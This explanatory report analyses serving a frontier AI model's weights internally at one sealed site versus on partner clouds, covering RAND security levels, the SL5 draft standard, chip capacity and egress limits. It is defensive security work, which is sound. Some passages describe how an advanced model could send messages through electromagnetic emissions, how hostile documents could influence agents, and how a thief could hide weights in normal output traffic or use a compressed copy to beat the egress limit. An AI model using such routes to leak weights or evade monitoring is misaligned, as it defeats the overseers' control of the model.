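# Serving a frontier AI model for internal research: one secured training site or partner clouds

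## What is the choice between serving at the training site and serving on partner clouds?

An AI laboratory such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind trains its strongest model in a large data centre and then runs many copies of it. Some copies serve customers, and others work for the laboratory itself, writing code, running experiments and producing data for the next model. The laboratory can run its internal copies at the training site, which is the secured data centre (or group of buildings at one location) where it trained the model. Alternatively, it can spread them over partner clouds, which are data centres that companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run for it under contract. Partner clouds offer more machines, but every site that runs the model holds a copy of it that a thief could steal.

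### Weights and the machines that hold them

A thief would try to copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), the American research institute, put the weights of frontier models at terabytes in size and explained that they are an attractive target because copying them avoids the enormous amounts of computing, data and know-how that training takes. It cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The thief would still need chips to run the model, at a cost RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. Once the weights are stolen, nobody can monitor the model or restrict its use.

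Encryption protects a model's weights on a disk or in transit, but they are harder to protect while the model is running (called inference or serving). To produce each token, the chips pass the text so far through the weights layer by layer, and fetching the weights from a disk every time would be far too slow. The weights therefore stay in the fast memory of the accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium) for as long as the model is in service. Accelerators also cannot compute on encrypted numbers at any useful speed, so the weights exist unencrypted somewhere inside the machine.

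A frontier model does not fit in the memory of a single accelerator chip. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's weights take up one terabyte and each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory. Five chips would hold the weights but leave no room for the text being processed, so the laboratory uses eight for each copy of the model. If one copy can serve 100 research agents at once, each an instance of the model working through a long task by itself, then 10,000 agents need 100 copies on 800 chips. The real ratios depend on the model and the hardware and could be very different, but once the existing copies are at capacity, running more agents requires more machines with the weights in memory.

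The agents' thinking drives this count, though, not their experiments. When an agent launches a small training run, the machines for that run never access the strong model's weights. The draft standard *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) relies on this difference. It confines every system with direct access to the weights to a sealed zone, the Weight Enclave, and lets the agents' experiments run outside it. Most people and programs that use a model only need to send text in and get text back, so a research effort can spread over many offices and clusters while the weights stay in one place, if that place is big enough.

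### Serving customers and serving the laboratory

RAND lists a model's internal deployment, for the organisation's own use, separately from its deployment to the public. Customers expect the model to be online at any hour, which limits how far a laboratory can isolate it. The laboratory knows its own staff and the networks they use, and staff can tolerate outages or a clumsy connection if their employer decides the security is worth it.

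However, internal copies have more access to the laboratory's systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 working across research, model training, security and safeguards, in some settings with no human operator. A customer's copy has no such access. Although internal inference is easier to isolate than customer service, the isolated environment contains more that could be damaged.

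For a time, the strongest model may have no outside users. Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6 within the company before releasing it, as it had done with its other frontier models. In April 2026, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release indefinitely and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The model's system card attributes the decision to withhold general release to the jump in capabilities. Anthropic's own staff used the model heavily, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026).

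In August, Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that Anthropic was making heavy use of an internal model for coding, agentic work and data generation, and had no plan to release it. Anthropic called the model a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) suggested two other possible reasons for keeping Model 2 internal. It might be highly specialised for internal work, or it might be too dangerous to release, if only because it would speed up competitors. There is not enough public information to tell which explanation is right.

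A model without customers does not need to run near them, so the usual commercial reason to spread it over many cloud regions does not apply. The only remaining reason is the need for capacity, which may become large. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as laboratories approach automated AI research, a frontier model's value will come more from its research inside the company than from sales.

### Owner, number of sites, hardening

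The phrase "own site or cloud" combines three questions: who owns the site, how many sites hold the weights, and how well each site is secured. A laboratory can answer each one separately, and most of the confusion in the debate comes from assuming that who owns the site determines the other two answers.

The training site may itself belong to a cloud company. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it said it had trained the model on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers. Amazon built Project Rainier, a very large cluster of its Trainium chips, for Anthropic to train and run Claude. For such a laboratory, keeping inference at the training site means staying with the partner. This is changing somewhat. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October 2026, says the company's "own datacenter buildout" is ramping up, and Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres for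 that reason.

A laboratory that owns its building controls who enters, but it must also guard the building, and an AI company may not do this better than Google or Microsoft. RAND says that organisations at the lowest security level gain considerable protection just by using modern cloud providers, and it advises them against home-made solutions. The cloud providers' advantage is less clear at higher security levels, because the requirements there concern physical access to the machines. Thiergart and colleagues would let only people with the highest internal clearance into the protected area unescorted, always in pairs, and would have them escort every vendor. A laboratory could impose that rule on a landlord's technicians too, if the contract allowed it.

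The number of sites is a separate matter. RAND treats additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a distinct attack route, because strong protection at one location does not protect a copy at another. Even at its second security level, RAND calls for the laboratory to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. The SL5 draft is stricter about each sealed zone, which must fit inside a single facility and so cannot span several data centres. However, the draft does not limit a laboratory to one zone, so a laboratory could have several sealed sites.

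Ownership and the number of sites are weak indicators of how well the sites are hardened against attack. A laboratory could rent one building from Amazon and equip it to hold off a foreign intelligence service, or it could own six buildings with ordinary commercial security. Most people would call the first arrangement "cloud" and the second "in-house", but the weights would very probably be safer in the first.

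### RAND's five levels and the attacker behind the fifth

Hardening, at least, has a common scale. RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop, and listed measures for each as a rough minimum. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some measures that bear on serving |
|---|---|---|
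| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Ordinary physical security of cloud data centres |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres; monitoring of weight copies across the network |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of output; confidential computing, which shields data in use from the machine's operator |
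| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the few most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

Security levels apply to systems, not companies, so a laboratory can hold its weights at SL3 in one place and at SL2 in another. The scale is less certain at the top than it appears in the table. RAND built it from interviews with about 30 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

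The draft standard of March 2026 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the laboratories, data-centre operators and government specialists. The group aims to make SL5 available to laboratories by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the task with a budget of up to $1 billion. They are backed by a state, with infrastructure and access that it has developed over decades. That backing affects what the budget can buy because, as RAND points out, a state that has already paid for its tools can mount one more operation for much less than the tools cost to develop.

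Even the most advanced states rarely run operations on this scale, but a laboratory could be a target if it is "approaching fully automated AI R&D", which Thiergart and colleagues describe as a primary use case for SL5. A model that can do AI research could help to build its own successor, and improvement could then come very fast. Other states would have strong reasons to obtain such a model or to stop a rival from using it. On this view, a fleet of internal research agents is exactly what SL5 is meant to protect. The argument depends on how close such automation is, for which Thiergart and colleagues rely on forecasts from the companies themselves: OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive estimates that AI may be one to two years from building its next generation autonomously.

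Such an attacker may also want to steal algorithmic secrets or commit sabotage. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that algorithmic secrets can be a couple of lines of code and are much harder to protect than terabytes of weights. She also argued that the incentive for sabotage grows when a rival has caught up and has no need to steal. Keeping the weights in one building does little to protect the secrets, because the people who know them go home in the evening and, according to Thiergart, would not agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. A single building has fewer entrances to guard against saboteurs, but anyone who got in could do more damage.

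### What level the laboratories have reached

No laboratory has published an independent rating of itself on RAND's scale. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few of the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. She cautioned that nobody states such things publicly. In the same month Anthropic described new measures to protect its weights against non-state attackers, including limits on how much data can leave its network and a requirement that two people approve sensitive actions. That goal is close to SL3 and doesn't cover attacks by states, which SL4 and SL5 address.

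A year or so later the estimates had moved up by perhaps one level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after April 2026, puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3. Its evidence for anything higher comes mainly from Anthropic, which allows only approved programs to run, an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but in the network, whereas SL4 calls for a limit in hardware. The essay also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's access. Gaining access to a model falls far short of copying its weights, but the group got in through another company, and a laboratory that serves from partner clouds depends on other companies at every site.

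In February 2026, Anthropic said its goal was to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but added that it could not promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Nobody claims to have reached Security Level 5 (SL5), and the SL5 Task Force judges in its undated mission statement, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice falls short of it. The group expects that, on the default path, laboratories will probably automate AI research before they reach that level.

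The newest evidence makes isolation look a little more feasible. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, cut off from outside networks, to find out how much this would reduce productivity. It also planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not concentrated on comparable physical protection, and it did not say how much of its internal inference would move to these environments.

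## Can one site serve the strongest model to a whole research effort?

One of today's largest data centres could probably use less than a fifth of its chips to run all the agents on Anthropic's main internal research platform. This estimate is rough because it depends on how many agents each chip can serve, which Anthropic does not publish. It also assumes the laboratory can spare those chips from training. It may not hold for long, because Anthropic's internal use of its models grew very fast in 2026.

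### The size of the largest sites

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its main measure is IT power, the electrical power available to the computing hardware. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. By 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to reach 2,263 MW and New Carlisle 1,925 MW, each about twice the capacity of the largest site in 2026.

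The number of chips at Colossus 2 is also fairly well known, because the owner disclosed it in a prospectus. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) cites about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips with 210 MW of power, about 110,000 of the newer GB300 with 220 MW, and at least 220,000 more GB300s with over 400 MW. The total is roughly 440,000 accelerators. Dividing the site's 946 MW among them gives about 2.15 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including each chip's share of the power for other equipment.

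Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, an older chip. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. By this measure, it was still the world's largest site in November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, although New Carlisle had more power.

A laboratory might not be able to turn a whole site into one sealed zone. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, so none of them has 440,000 chips there to itself. A "site" may also be several buildings with no network between them, because Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, usually when they are less than 10 km apart. If "single facility" in the SL5 draft means a single building, a sealed zone might hold only one of Colossus 2's clusters,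 or about 110,000 chips.

The power figures are also estimates. Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about what each chip can do.

### How many agents there are, and how hard they work

The best public figure for demand comes from a post Anthropic published in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* put the number at over 30,000. The count excludes any agents on other platforms, but it may include some that were running smaller models, which do not need the same protection.

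According to the post, Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If all of them came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. That is slow for a program, but agents spend much of their time waiting for tests to finish or files to load.

The number of tokens behind each decision is not public. An agent would average about 12 tokens per second if it wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning and commands per decision, or about 50 if it wrote 4,000. Some of the billion decisions may have come from other platforms, in which case the agents on the main platform were even slower.

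### The calculation

The number of agents that a site can serve follows from five quantities:

*agents served = site power × share given to internal inference ÷ power per accelerator × tokens per second per accelerator ÷ tokens per second per agent*

If a laboratory gave 10% of Colossus 2's 946 MW to internal inference, it would have 94.6 MW, enough to power 47,300 accelerators if each needs 2 kW. If each accelerator produces 100 tokens per second, the total is 4.73 million tokens per second, enough for about 94,600 agents that each use 50 tokens per second. If each accelerator produces only 20 tokens per second, the same chips can serve about 18,900 agents, well below the 30,000 that Anthropic already runs.

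Using the real figure of 2.15 kW per accelerator hardly changes the two results, which become 88,000 and 17,600 agents. The other three inputs are still assumptions. The laboratory can choose, within limits, the share that goes to internal inference. The two token rates are harder to change, and together they determine how many agents one chip can serve. At 100 tokens per second per chip and 50 per agent, each chip serves two agents. If the chip rate falls to 20 and the agent rate stays at 50, each agent needs 2.5 chips.

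The table instead shows how many chips a given number of agents would need. All three ratios are illustrative. The first comes from the earlier example of a model copy that runs on eight chips and serves 100 agents. The percentages are shares of Colossus 2's 440,000 accelerators.

| Agents per chip | Chips for 30,000 agents | Chips for 300,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 2,400 (0.5%) | 24,000 (5%) |
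| 2 | 15,000 (3%) | 150,000 (34%) |
| 0.4 | 75,000 (17%) | 750,000 (170%) |

At 30,000 agents, even the worst of these cases would fit on one site, in a single cluster of 110,000 chips. If the agents average about 12 tokens per second rather than 50, every ratio based on 50 improves about fourfold. On these figures, a laboratory with a site like Colossus 2 to itself could serve today's agents there, though in the worst case it would have to give up a noticeable part of its training capacity.

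### Why memory decides how many agents a chip can serve

The number of agents per chip varies so much mainly because of memory. In the earlier example, the eight chips have 1.6 terabytes of memory in total and the model's weights take up 1 terabyte, which leaves 600 gigabytes for the agents' work.

The chips need this space because they store intermediate results for every token of an agent's text so far. Without these results, the chips would have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. If the results take 6 gigabytes per agent, the eight chips have room for 100 agents. But research agents often work with very long texts, such as a large codebase or the records of several hours of experiments. At 30 gigabytes each, only 20 agents fit.

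Memory also limits speed. To produce one more token for every agent, the chips read the weights once and then read each agent's stored results. Because one read of the weights is enough for all the agents, a copy of the model produces far more tokens per chip when it serves many agents than when it serves only a few.

If the chips can read through their whole memory 40 times per second, each agent gets 40 tokens per second when the memory is full, however many agents there are. A hundred agents then receive 4,000 tokens per second, or 500 per chip. Twenty agents receive 800, or 100 per chip. If the texts are so long that only four agents fit, the output falls to 20 per chip. The high and low values in the worked example could therefore come from the same model on the same chips, with agents working on texts of different lengths.

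Many models use only part of their weights for each token, and engineers can compress the stored results or move them to slower memory while an agent waits. Both raise the number of agents per chip. However, the calculation counts only the tokens that agents write. Agents usually read far more than they write, and processing a new file or a long error log also uses chip time.

A larger model can reduce the number of agents each chip serves. If the weights grow to two terabytes, the laboratory needs about sixteen chips per copy instead of eight. If each agent's stored results also double, those sixteen chips still serve only 100 agents, half as many per chip. Laboratories do not usually publish the size of their strongest models, and the next one may be larger. A site with spare capacity this year could be too small after one model upgrade, even if the number of agents stays the same.

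### What else needs the chips

A single training run can occupy most of a training site's chips for weeks or months. In an earlier projection, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends held. Colossus 2 is due to reach only about 1.8 million in early 2027. If the projection is right, the largest runs will need more than one such site, and serving agents would take chips away from them. A laboratory could give the agents more chips between runs of this size.

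The newest sites are also the best suited to training. In a large training run, the chips work in step, so a slow chip holds up the rest. A model copy serving agents runs on a small group of chips and doesn't have to wait for other groups, so mixing chip types at a site matters less. Tom's Hardware, citing a report by the brokerage Mirae Asset, reported that SpaceXAI had moved its core training to Colossus 2, which has uniform chips, while Anthropic was using the older, mixed Colossus 1 for inference. A laboratory that keeps its internal inference at the training site uses its best training chips for work that older ones could do.

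Still, training and other work can share a site. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting out capacity there and at Colossus 1. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion per month for its share of the capacity.

Training now includes a great deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, which is inference. A program or another model then scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Suppose one update uses 1,000 tasks with 64 attempts each, and each attempt takes 20,000 tokens, for a total of 1.28 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second each, the 44,000 chips from the worked example would take almost five minutes to generate the tokens for one update and more than three days for a thousand updates.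 The chips that do this work hold the newest version of the weights, so they need as much protection as the ones that serve the agents.

The agents' experiments may need more chips than the agents themselves. If each of 30,000 agents kept eight chips busy with a small training run, the experiments would occupy 240,000 chips, over three times the number needed to serve the agents in the table's worst case. Most of these runs don't use the strong model's weights, so the laboratory could move them to another site to free capacity. Experiments on the strong model itself, such as tests of its abilities or attempts to train it further, would be harder to move.

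Other internal uses add to the load. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reported that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to run experiments, evaluations and safety audits, produce training data, and write and review code. Mint reported that a monitor checks every action by the agents before they can carry it out, and that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts per week for further automated review. Any of these monitors that are language models also need chips, though a smaller model may be enough for most of the checks.

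### How laboratories divide their computing power

Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, is the best public source on how an AI laboratory divides its computing spending. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware calculated the split for the first half of 2026, when the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure.

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
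|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $119 million (5%) | $640 million (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The last row grew almost fivefold in a year and now accounts for about two-thirds of the total. It covers all the work that competes for a training site, including training runs, experiments and internal inference, and Anthropic does not break it down further. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. The shares are also of spending, not chips. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and a dollar may buy more capacity on one type than on another.

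The September post also reports, according to Mint, that about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work between 13 and 20 July. Within research and development driven by AI, the safety share was about 12%. Anthropic can therefore separate the work its agents drive from the rest, at least for a sample week, and could probably publish the size of that part. That figure would be the most useful missing number for the calculation because it would replace the assumed 10%.

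Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total computing power at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the power capacity the company has disclosed. That figure seems to describe the end of 2025. Colossus 2 now has about two-thirds as much at one location. OpenAI has probably added a lot of capacity since then, but the comparison suggests that a single site can hold a substantial part of what a leading laboratory owns or rents. If internal inference takes 10% or 20% of a laboratory's computing power, it could fit into such a site. It is less clear whether the laboratory would be willing to take those chips away from training.

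### Peaks in demand

The figure of 30,000 agents is typical for August, but demand will sometimes be much higher. Researchers may all launch agents before a deadline, or hundreds of teams may repeat their tests when a new model arrives. A peak of three times the typical level would be 90,000 agents. At two agents per chip, they would need 45,000 chips, about a tenth of Colossus 2. At 0.4 agents per chip, they would need 225,000 chips, more than half of the site.

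A laboratory can either build enough capacity for peak demand or build less and let the agents wait. If it builds for the peak, it can use the spare chips at quiet times for other work, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning. If it builds less, the agents are less useful because they do no research while they wait.

Anthropic can now avoid much of the problem because all of its work draws on the same pool of chips. Researchers can use more of them when customers are asleep, and customers can use more when researchers need fewer. A sealed site for internal work would end most of this sharing. Internal agents could not run on chips in the customers' data centres, because those chips would then have to hold the protected weights. The laboratory would therefore need more chips in total to do the same work.

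Anthropic can also rent more computers when it runs short. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that the company spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026. This capacity cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic doesn't say how it divided the short-term capacity between customers and research. A laboratory that kept its strongest model in one sealed site could run that model on rented computers only after securing the rented site to the same standard.

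### If the number of agents grows tenfold

The growth of internal use is the strongest reason to doubt that one site will be enough. Citing the amended prospectus of November 2026, Rai reported that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude rose more than 250-fold between January and September. This means it doubled about once a month, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes less than four months. The computing capacity of the largest site has grown much more slowly, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes almost two years.

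The 250-fold figure overstates the growth in the number of agents if agents have switched to more expensive models or now work on longer texts. Anthropic values its internal use at the prices it charges customers, so an agent that moves to a model at twice the price counts double even if it does the same amount of work. Either change can also increase the need for chips, since more expensive models are often larger, but not necessarily in proportion to the price.

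Growth at this pace also can't continue for long, because the company's computing power grows much more slowly. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reported that spending on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 was 329% higher than a year earlier, or about 4.3 times as high. Internal use could grow 250-fold only because it started as a small share of the total. Once it is a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total does, or as fast as the models become cheaper to run. Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Part of that came from a lower price, but even if all of it came from efficiency, the same chips would do only about 1.7 times as much work.

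A tenfold increase from today's level is still plausible. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If agents do speed up research that much, the company will want more of them. In the middle row of the first table, 300,000 agents would take up a third of Colossus 2, which a laboratory might accept. In the bottom row, the same number would need 750,000 chips, far more than the site has. Colossus 2's planned expansion to 1,531 MW would add room for roughly 270,000 chips at today's power per chip, so even the finished site would fall short. Newer chips that serve more agents each could close the gap, but longer texts or a larger model could widen it.

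The laboratory's total capacity may also outgrow any single location. Anthropic has secured up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon alone, about five times the present size of New Carlisle. If internal inference took 15% of that, it would need 750 MW, which is almost three-quarters of New Carlisle today and about 40% of the site that Amazon and Anthropic plan to complete in 2028. One site could still hold it, but would have much less room for training.

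A laboratory that relies on one site therefore has to build well ahead of demand. SpaceXAI took almost eight months from clearing the land for Colossus 2 to running its first cluster, and about eight more to reach 946 MW. A research effort that doubles its use every month grows about 250-fold in eight months. If the laboratory underestimates demand, it must limit the number of agents, give routine tasks to a smaller model or slow down training until the next building is ready.

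## What does it take to serve a model inside one sealed site?

A sealed site can serve research agents if it already holds almost everything they need. The model runs on machines with no path to the internet, next to a small set of approved programs, and its answers leave through a channel too narrow to carry the weights. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard describes such a site in detail but leaves open some of the numbers that matter most for serving. The channel looks workable for as many agents as Anthropic ran in August, but it would protect the weights much less with ten times as many.

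### A closed network with a smaller one inside it

The outer part of the design is the SL5 Network, on which a laboratory develops, trains and runs its protected models. It connects to no outside network, but encrypted links can join several buildings within it, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco. Thiergart and colleagues want two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

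Every computer and terminal on this network is in a Red Zone, a hardened area that follows an adapted version of the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Red Zones contain no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and people enter through interlocking doors that stop anyone from following a colleague in. The walls block radio signals because computers give off faint emissions from which a capable spy can recover data. An advanced model might also deliberately alter these emissions to send messages. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also ask for shielded racks around the machines that process the weights. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

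The Weight Enclaves are the sealed zones inside this network for training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings. A laboratory is not allowed to connect its enclaves directly by network, so staff must carry a new model's weights from one to another on encrypted disks. The draft does not settle whether an enclave needs its own building or only a separate room or rack. If it needs a building, the laboratory can't use the spare space there for experiments, which makes a sealed site less efficient.

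A program can run in an enclave only if the laboratory has tested it and signed it cryptographically. The accelerators check the signature themselves and won't run unsigned programs, even if an attacker controls the server they are plugged into. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclave, so researchers can't experiment with code in a live session where the weights are held.

Signatures alone are not enough, because an attacker might combine approved operations, each harmless by itself, to copy data out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or that the laboratory could merge operations into larger blocks and verify each block as a whole. It is not yet clear that either defence works for real training and inference, and today's accelerators have other security gaps.

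Sensitive operations on the weights require approval from two people, including at least one weight custodian with the highest clearance. The laboratory decides which operations count. The rule makes sense for loading a new model or changing the egress limit, but nobody could apply it to each request from 30,000 agents or to each step of reinforcement learning, which may change the weights every few minutes. The custodians would have to approve a whole training run at once and rely on the signed code to do only what they approved.

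The laboratory's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the finished site. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this internal certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Official guidance for AI data centres is at an early stage. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which analyses threats and security gaps and offers basic recommendations.

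### One request, from the terminal and back

A scientist who wants to know why a small test model becomes unstable late in training would leave her phone outside, pass through the interlocking doors and sit down at a wired terminal.

A researcher may have trouble even getting to a terminal, because the rule against unescorted entry covers every Red Zone and every terminal is in one. Read literally, the draft requires an ordinary researcher either to have the same clearance as the people who look after the weights or to work all day beside someone who has it. A laboratory with hundreds of researchers would struggle to staff this. A later version may need a lighter rule for rooms that contain only terminals.

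Her request travels as text over the encrypted link to the data centre and enters the enclave through a controlled interface. A signed serving program passes it to a copy of the model. In the full design, the text stays encrypted until it is inside the accelerator, which decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer before passing it to the host server.

The agent reasons about the problem and writes a short program to test its first idea. This program can't run in the enclave because nobody has tested or signed it. Instead, it is sent out, subject to the egress limit, to a confined machine in the outer network. That machine has few privileges and no access to the weights. It trains a small model and sends the results back to the agent. These results don't count against the egress limit, which applies only to outbound data. After perhaps forty such rounds, the agent sends the scientist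 a report.

Suppose the agent writes 100,000 tokens during the task, of which 90,000 are reasoning that nobody outside needs. If the serving program keeps the reasoning inside, only 10,000 tokens cross the boundary. At two bytes per token, that is 20 kilobytes, and a model with two terabytes of weights is 100 million times larger.

For this kind of work, the scientist would mostly notice the lack of internet access. If the agent needs a new paper or software library, someone must bring it in through a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it for hidden instructions, poisoned training data and other attacks on the model, and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. A hostile document could therefore still get in and influence the agents,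 even though the closed network makes it hard to get data out.

Scientists who study the strong model itself would have a harder time. They work with the weights directly, so every change to their code needs testing and a signature. If each review took two hours, a researcher who now tries twenty small changes in an afternoon would get through two. The draft does not estimate the effect of this delay. It may well hurt the best researchers most, because improving the strongest model is the laboratory's main business.

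The rule about experiments also affects the site's capacity. In the earlier illustration, 240,000 chips ran the agents' experiments, and under the draft this work must stay on the SL5 Network. A laboratory short of space could move it to another data centre, but only one with Red Zones and no outside connections. Renting ordinary cloud machines for the experiments would break the rules, even though those machines would never hold the strong model's weights.

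### How long the weights would take to leave

Software controls can fail, and the attacker in the draft has years to find a way around them. The egress limit is there for that case. A hardware device at the edge of the enclave passes only a fixed number of bytes per second, whatever the software on either side tries to send. It must let the agents' answers through, so the laboratory first has to work out how much they need:

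*outbound need = agents × tokens per second per agent × bytes per token*

*time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ outbound limit*

For example, 30,000 agents that each emit 50 tokens per second, at two bytes per token, need 3 megabytes per second (MB/s). If the laboratory sets the limit at that rate, a thief who controls the whole channel would need about 7.7 days to copy 2 terabytes (TB) of weights. Over an ordinary data-centre link of 100 gigabits per second, the same copy would take less than three minutes.

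The laboratory can gain much more time by sending out less text. If nine-tenths of the output is reasoning that stays in the enclave, the bandwidth needed falls to 0.3 MB/s and the copying time rises to about 77 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the reasoning inside. They add that the strong model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a less capable model in the outer network would carry out. Sending a 2,000-token plan instead of 10,000 tokens of commands would cut the traffic by another factor of five, but the weaker model might do the work less well.

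All the cases in this table are illustrative. The rate of 12 tokens per second is the lower of the two earlier estimates for Anthropic's agents.

| Agents and their speed | Share of text that leaves | Outbound need | Time to copy 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 at 50 tokens per second | All | 3 MB/s | 7.7 days |
| 30,000 at 50 tokens per second | One-tenth | 0.3 MB/s | 77 days |
| 30,000 at 12 tokens per second | One-tenth | 0.072 MB/s | About 320 days |
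| 300,000 at 50 tokens per second | One-tenth | 3 MB/s | 7.7 days |

Thiergart and colleagues state that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that a laboratory needs other controls where this does not hold. Whether it holds depends on the period. At 0.3 MB/s, the agents send out 26 gigabytes per day, or 1.3% of the size of the weights, but after 77 days the total equals the size of the weights. As the last row shows, a tenfold increase in agents cancels the whole benefit of keeping the reasoning inside. A larger model would help, since doubling the weights doubles the time, but the use of agents has been growing much faster than model size.

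The draft does not specify how many days are enough. Against an attacker who can spend years, 77 days is short. A sensible target might be the time until a better model replaces this one, because a stolen copy would then be worth less. If that takes six months, the limit on outgoing data has to be about 0.13 MB/s, which gives each of the 30,000 agents roughly two visible tokens per second. If nine-tenths of the tokens stay inside the site, agents that write 12 tokens per second would fit within that limit, but agents that write 50 would not. Whether the limit is workable therefore depends on how fast the agents write, which is the same unpublished rate that the number of chips depends on.

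A thief could hardly use the whole channel for 77 days, because no agent would receive an answer and the staff would notice within minutes. A careful thief would hide the weights in a small part of the normal traffic. At a tenth of the channel's 0.3 MB/s, the theft would take more than two years. To catch such attempts, Thiergart and colleagues add monitoring to the hardware limit, which holds even if the monitoring fails. The monitoring includes counting the bytes that leave and searching for data hidden in ordinary text.

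Some of the assumptions make the defence look stronger than it is, though. Two bytes can represent only about 65,000 different tokens, and many models use more. Uncompressed English text takes around four bytes per token, so sending it that way would double the outbound capacity the site needs. Laboratories often serve models with less precise numbers to save memory, and if a copy half the size worked almost as well, a thief could send it out in half the time. Doubling the outbound capacity and halving the size of the copy would together reduce the 77 days to about 19.

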